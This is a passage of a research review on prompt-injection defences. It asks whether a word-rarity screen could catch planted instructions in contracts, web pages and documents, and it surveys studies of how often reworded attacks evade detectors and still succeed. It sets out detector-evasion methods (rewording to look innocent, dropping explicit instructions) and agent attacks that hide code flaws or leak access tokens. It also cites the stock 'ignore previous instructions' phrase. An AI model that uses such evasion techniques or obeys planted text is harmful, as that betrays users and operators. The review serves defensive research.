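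PARSE rewrites more selectively. It identifies the document's field, scores each sentence from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be an injection, and lists the document's facts. It then rewrites the suspicious sentences and checks that the facts are still there. Only 41 per cent of the documents went through all these steps, because an earlier check classified the rest as containing few directions or recommendations. Those received an ordinary paraphrase, although Pai had found no evidence that ordinary paraphrasing helped.

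With PARSE, 19 attacks succeeded, 12 fewer than with no defence. The p-value for this difference was 0.014, above the 0.0071 threshold Pai set to correct for seven comparisons. Llama Guard 4 met the threshold, but it stopped more than a quarter of the users' tasks from being completed. Pai didn't test attackers who knew how PARSE worked, and warns that because PARSE preserves facts, it could also preserve an instruction presented as a fact.

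PARSE's sentence scores, available for 84 of the 122 documents, are the part of it closest to a screen. Planted sentences averaged 0.406 and genuine ones 0.019. Genuine sentences containing words like "shall" and "must" averaged only 0.022. At a threshold of 0.6, the scorer would flag 42.2 per cent of planted sentences and none of the 104 genuine ones with such words. A language model told which field a document belongs to can therefore find some planted text without mistaking ordinary authoritative wording for an attack. However, models from the same family wrote and scored the planted passages, which may have made the task easier.

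### What this implies for a rarity score

None of these studies measured a rarity score, so the case against one is an inference from how idf works. If the reference corpus comes from the same profession, words such as "provision", "margin" and "recommendation" have low idf values, so a planted passage made of them would score about the same as the text around it, as in the earlier example of a firm that reads security advisories.

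Legal drafting habits make a close match likely. *The Extent of Repetition in Contract Language* (Simonson, Broderick and Herr, 2019) explains that lawyers usually adapt an existing contract, so new wording is less common than in other kinds of writing.

The same repetition could also make an unfamiliar word easier to notice. Four of the five instructions in legal style mention automated reviewers or automated extraction, which older contracts seldom do. Suppose "artificial" appears in five of the 510 CUAD contracts, giving it an idf of 4.62. A company name that appears in only one contract has an idf of 6.23, and almost every contract contains such names. A screen based on the rarest word would flag the names first, and a screen based on the mean would barely register one word among several hundred. The harmless request to mention the effective date would score much the same as the attacks,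 since it also addresses an AI reviewer. The passages in Pai's studies could avoid mentioning AI, because a false conclusion can read like an analyst's own.

Poor scans would also cause trouble. Heimann and colleagues checked 120 contracts from each collection and found words broken by stray spaces, such as "Govern ment", in 90 per cent of the company's contracts and all of the CUAD ones. The damage explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in the guards' scores. It would probably affect a rarity score more, because that score depends on exact spelling, unless the reference corpus contained the same broken words.

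Scoring words against a general reference corpus may not help separate attacks from clean text. *Readable Contracts, part 2*, a post on legal writing, summarises research showing that contracts use more words that are rare in everyday English. A planted clause would score high, but so would the genuine clauses around it, and a threshold high enough to avoid flagging harmless contracts would also miss the planted clause.

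The inference is weaker when the documents cover general topics. A rarity score might catch a passage of financial analysis on a travel page, just as mean idf detected Thornton's planted security documents far better in Wikipedia than in a security forum.

The nearest direct evidence comes from *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), which measured the perplexity of planted passages meant to make a system's answers vague. In a collection of financial texts, the planted passages had a mean perplexity of 11.4, compared with 20.1 for genuine ones. The AUC was 0.197, so a screen that flagged high-perplexity text would have rated a genuine passage as more suspicious than a planted one about four times out of five. On two collections of general questions, the AUCs were 0.548 and 0.760. Perplexity depends on word order and fluency as well as word rarity, so mean idf might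 not have ranked the financial passages backwards.

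## Reworded attacks: how often detectors miss them and how often they still work

An injection written to match a contract or a financial report may get past a detector, but it does no harm unless the model then follows it. Studies of detectors often measure only whether the text gets through. *AttackEval* (2026), for example, defines attack success as the share of prompts that reach the model unfiltered. Shire and Kim use a similar definition and exclude any later harm because it depends on the model and the application. That is a reasonable way to study a filter, but rewording that helps an injection get past a detector may also make the model less likely to follow it.

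The joint rate is the share of all attacks that both pass the detector and work. If m is the share that the detector misses, and s′ is the share of those missed attacks that work, then

joint rate = m × s′.

Multiplying the miss rate m by the overall success rate s gives the share of attacks that are both missed and successful only if the detector misses attacks that work as often as attacks that fail. If a detector misses 80 per cent of attacks and 30 per cent of all attacks work, that share is 24 per cent under this assumption, but could be anywhere from 10 to 30 per cent without it. The estimates for Pai's attacks in the last section relied on the same assumption.

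### Rewriting 91 attacks to pass two detectors

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) measured how often the same attacks evaded detectors and how often they succeeded. The detectors were ProtectAI v2 and the larger Prompt Guard 2 model, both neural classifiers. The attacks, taken from BIPIA, were instructions added to the end of e-mails and tables. Some were meant to insert scams or false information into the model's answer, and others to change its form, for example by translating it or replacing words with emoji.

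Biswas first ran 210 attacks in their original wording against two small open models, asking each model to summarise the documents containing them. On the smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, 43 per cent of the attacks worked, 29 per cent worked and were missed by ProtectAI v2, and 23 per cent worked and were missed by Prompt Guard 2. Attacks that the detectors missed worked about as often as those they caught.

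A language model then rewrote 91 of the attacks, 13 from each of seven categories, to read like ordinary document text. For each detector, Biswas kept the lowest-scoring version of each attack and tested it on Qwen2.5-3B.

| | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2, larger |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, original wording | 64.8% | 59.3% |
| Missed, reworded | 86.8% | 98.9% |
| Worked, original wording | 38.5% | 38.5% |
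| Worked, reworded | 19.8% | 15.4% |
| Missed and worked, reworded | 16.5% | 15.4% |
| 95% interval for the joint rate | 8.8–24.2% | 8.8–23.1% |

Biswas stresses that an automated rewriter can turn about one injection in six into a working attack that the detector misses. But the original wording probably did better, because rewording got more attacks past the detectors but stopped too many from working. If success was independent of detection, as it roughly was among the 210 attacks, about 25 per cent of the 91 originals both worked and evaded ProtectAI v2, and about 23 per cent both worked and evaded Prompt Guard 2. The size of the loss from rewording is uncertain, because the intervals are wide and don't allow for the rewriter producing different text on another run.

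An attacker can also keep the original wording. With no detector, 38.5 per cent of the attacks worked. With Prompt Guard 2 in place, an attacker could expect about 23 per cent to work if all were left unchanged and 15.4 per cent if all were reworded. Against a well-informed attacker, the detector therefore lowers the success rate from 38.5 to about 23 per cent. Rewording doesn't recover the difference because it makes the attacks less effective. An attacker who could test each attack against the detector first would do somewhat better by rewording only those it caught.

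That benefit came with many false alarms. Biswas had set the thresholds to flag 1 per cent of harmless chat prompts, but at those thresholds ProtectAI v2 flagged 39.7 per cent of harmless documents and Prompt Guard 2 flagged 14.5 per cent. With thresholds reset to flag 1 per cent of harmless documents, attackers would have little reason to reword anything, because ProtectAI v2 missed at least 98 per cent of the original attacks and Prompt Guard 2 missed 68 per cent of those with harmful content and 96 per cent of the rest.

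### Which attacks kept their force

The effect of rewording varied widely between categories. This table converts the published percentages into counts out of 13.

| Category | Originals that worked | Reworded, passed ProtectAI v2 and worked | Reworded, passed Prompt Guard 2 and worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji substitution | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| Scams and fraud | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Base encoding | 5 | 2 | 3 |
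| Translation | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Misinformation | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversed text | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Substitution ciphers | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Emoji substitution remained mostly effective against ProtectAI v2, with a joint rate of 69.2 per cent and an interval of 46 to 92 per cent. It supplied nine of the 15 successes against that detector, so the overall figure depends heavily on one kind of attack. Biswas concludes that rewording works best on the most dangerous category, but scams did slightly better against Prompt Guard 2. "Dangerous" here also means likely to work rather than harmful. A link to a scam could do more harm than a summary full of emoji, which is a nuisance, because it could cost someone money.

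A separate experiment suggests why the detectors were easy to evade. ProtectAI v2 gave harmless-sounding instructions an average score of 0.523 on their own but only 0.070 inside a document. The instructions scored 0.007 when surrounded by 600 characters of coherent text but 0.600 with the same amount of neutral padding, so length did not cause the drop. Prompt Guard 2 scored them near zero in every setting, apparently because it responds mainly to harmful content. A mean rarity score would behave differently from both, since coherent prose would lower it exactly as much as the same words in random order.

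Rewording that helps an attack evade one detector can make another more likely to catch it. Biswas added text to attacks to persuade a language-model judge that they were safe. The judge's miss rate rose from 70.8 to 80.9 per cent, but Prompt Guard 2's fell from 55.7 to 4.3 per cent and ProtectAI v2's from 68.1 to 18.6 per cent. Biswas attributes the fall to vocabulary in the added text that resembled an injection. A detector that reacts to words and needs little compute could therefore complement a language model that evaluates meaning, although a rarity score would help only if the persuasive text used rare words.

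The joint rate also fell in a test of jailbreaks, prompts meant to get a model to drop its safety rules. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence that first compares each prompt with a store of known attacks and then passes it to a second check. GPT-4o-mini reworded 1,440 jailbreaks to make them less similar to the stored ones. Of the reworded prompts, 1.4 per cent got through both checks and worked, compared with 4.9 per cent of the originals.

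That fall happened partly because the checks caught more of the reworded prompts, and partly because the ones that got through worked less often. Of the 48 reworded prompts that got through, 20 worked (42 per cent), compared with about 71 per cent of the originals that got through. The rewording replaced words with synonyms, which tend to be rarer, as Mozes and colleagues found with film reviews. A rarity score might therefore have caught some of these prompts, but nobody tested one.

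### Keyword patterns under paraphrase

In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) tested a fixed keyword filter with eight patterns. The attacks covered five of the ten risk categories on the list for language-model applications from OWASP, a software security community. In an initial set, the filter stopped all six jailbreaks and both attempts to extract the system prompt. Maiorano then wrote a broader set of 60 attacks and had Gemini 2.5 Flash paraphrase each one five times.

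| Risk category | Originals blocked | Paraphrases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection and jailbreaks | 4 of 20 (20%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| System prompt leakage | 2 of 8 (25%) | 0 of 40 (0%) |
| Three other categories | 0 of 32 | 0 of 160 |

The filter's perfect score on the first set was misleading even before paraphrasing, because it blocked only six of the 28 attacks in the two categories it was meant to cover. The further drop is partly due to the test's design, which barred Gemini from using the original trigger words. The published p-values of 0.04 and 0.02 also overstate the evidence, because they were calculated as if the paraphrases were independent, when each group of five came from the same original.

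The test also cannot show how many paraphrases would have worked. Most of the targets were simple programs that imitated a chatbot, and Maiorano checked only 15 of the 300 paraphrases to see whether they kept the original aim. Another target put the filter in front of a real model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and blocked exactly the same share. Maiorano infers that the model's own safety training added no measurable protection. However, the test counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained one fixed phrase, so it may have missed refusals that Gemini worded differently.

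### Web-page attacks without an explicit instruction

Liu and colleagues benchmarked detectors for web agents, separating attacks that contained an explicit instruction from those that didn't. Of the 991 malicious texts, 390 contained no explicit instruction. These came from two attacks. One adds form fields to a page to collect personal details, and the other alters product images so that captioning software describes them misleadingly. The table shows recall for the best of five text detectors and for all five combined, where a text counts as caught if any of the five flagged it.

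| Malicious text | Explicit instruction | Best detector | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form fields | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Form fields | No | 0% | 0% |
| Image captions | Yes | 40.4% | 40.4% |
| Image captions | No | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Forum comments and issue reports | Yes | 60.7% | 60.7% |
| Pop-ups | Yes | 0.9% | 1.4% |

The detectors did much better on attacks that told the agent what to do, except for pop-ups. Liu and colleagues attribute the exception to extra text that obscured the instruction. GPT-4o caught 75.5 per cent of the pop-up attacks when it checked screenshots instead of text, so an attack that gets past a text detector may still be obvious from the page's appearance.

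The researchers also rewrote the forum comments and issue reports by hand to remove the explicit instructions. Recall for PromptArmor, which uses GPT-4o to look for injections, fell from 70.2 to 35.7 per cent. The main results give its recall on the original texts as 60.7 per cent, so the drop was between 25 and 35 points. The researchers did not test the rewritten comments on an agent, so the share of attacks that both evade detection and work could have risen or fallen.

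None of the five detectors measured word rarity. A form field's label usually uses words found on thousands of other forms, so a rarity score would probably miss the same texts, but for a different reason.

### Rewording that cost the attacker nothing

Some attacks don't seem to depend on their exact wording. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that review proposed code changes on GitHub. One attack was meant to make the agent overlook a security flaw, and another to make it reveal an access token. The researchers placed each attack either in a configuration file, which the agent treats as instructions from its operator, or in the description of the proposed change.

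Claude Opus 4.8 wrote ten paraphrases of each attack for each location, and the researchers ran each paraphrase once against an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5. The location of the text mattered far more than its wording. All 20 paraphrases in configuration files worked and all 20 in descriptions failed, as the originals had.

Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72 per cent, so the test could have missed a modest drop in success. It was unlikely to miss a drop as large as the one in *Confidently Wrong*, where success fell by about half or more. The results most likely differ because Isbarov and colleagues had no detector to evade, so their paraphrases could remain clear commands, while Biswas selected the versions that looked most innocent. The agents and attacks also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of that selection.

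Removing suspicious wording can even help an attacker. *Decision Hijacking* (Wu and Lim, 2026) studied Jev, a model that chooses from a fixed list of actions instead of writing text. In 510 test cases, a plain injected request got Jev to choose the attacker's action in 2.0 per cent of calls. Adding the stock phrase about ignoring previous instructions, which keyword filters look for, reduced this to zero. A version in natural conversational wording succeeded in 1.3 per cent. The differences are small in absolute terms, and Wu and Lim note that similar phrases had strengthened attacks on some text-writing agents.

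The effect of rewording also depends on the model. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) reports an attack on payment agents that still worked after paraphrasing on some models but not all. It succeeded in 80.6 per cent of trials in English, in every trial in German, Spanish and Japanese, and in 44.4 per cent in Russian. A rarity score based on English text should easily flag most of the translated versions, but it should also flag every harmless message in those languages.

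### How often current agents follow injected text

The models in the rewording tests were mostly small or old, and recent ones follow injections less often. OpenAI updated its GPT-5.6 system card, a report on a model's safety tests, in August 2026. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks generated by an automated attacker. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time. That is a tenth of the rate at which Qwen2.5-3B followed Biswas's original attacks, though the comparison is rough because the tests used different attacks.

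In September 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external benchmark of indirect injections. But newer models don't resist injections by every route. In the GitHub tests, six of nine models refused every injection placed in a description or issue report, except one designed only to run up costs. Seven of the nine, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, followed both attacks placed in configuration files, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted them.

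A low success rate for single attempts can also understate the risk, because an attacker may try many times. VentureBeat reported figures from a system card that Anthropic released in February 2026. In one test without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and 78.6 per cent of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1 per cent. If attempts were independent, the rate without safeguards would have reached about 79 per cent after only eight, so attacks evidently succeeded quickly against some targets but failed repeatedly against others.

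If a screen caught nothing, the joint rate for GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's indirect tests would be at its maximum, the attack success rate of 3.77 per cent. A screen that caught a fifth of attacks regardless of their strength would lower the joint rate to about 3.0 per cent. The reduction would be much larger if the screen caught the attacks that still work on a strong model, and much smaller if it missed them because they were written most like ordinary text.

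### Measuring the cost for a rarity score

Nobody has yet measured how often reworded injections both get past a rarity screen and still work. The joint rates above come from neural classifiers and from a defence that compares prompts with known attacks, so applying them to rare words relies on reasoning about how the screen works. To pass a rarity screen, an attacker has to use words that are common in the reference corpus. If that makes injections less effective, the screen reduces harm even when it flags few of them, but it won't have this effect if effective injections already use common words.

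Evidence is mixed on whether attacks become less effective when they avoid rare words. The synonym attacks that Mozes and colleagues limited to common words became much less effective, though someone writing an injection has more freedom. But the stock phrase about previous instructions, or a planted clause in the ordinary vocabulary of contracts, would probably pass the detector without rewording. Where reworded attacks score the same as clean text, screening helps only to the extent that rewording has weakened them.

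A proper test would run the same attacks against a current agent in three versions: the original wording, a paraphrase chosen to score low on rarity, and a paraphrase chosen without looking at the score. Comparing the two paraphrases would show how much avoiding rare words weakens an attack, apart from any loss caused by poor paraphrasing. Biswas could not separate the two effects because the third version was missing.

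The test would also need many more attacks than the 91 in *Confidently Wrong*. Researchers would need about 380 separate attacks for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the joint rate from 23 to 15 per cent. They would need somewhat fewer if every attack appeared in all three versions.
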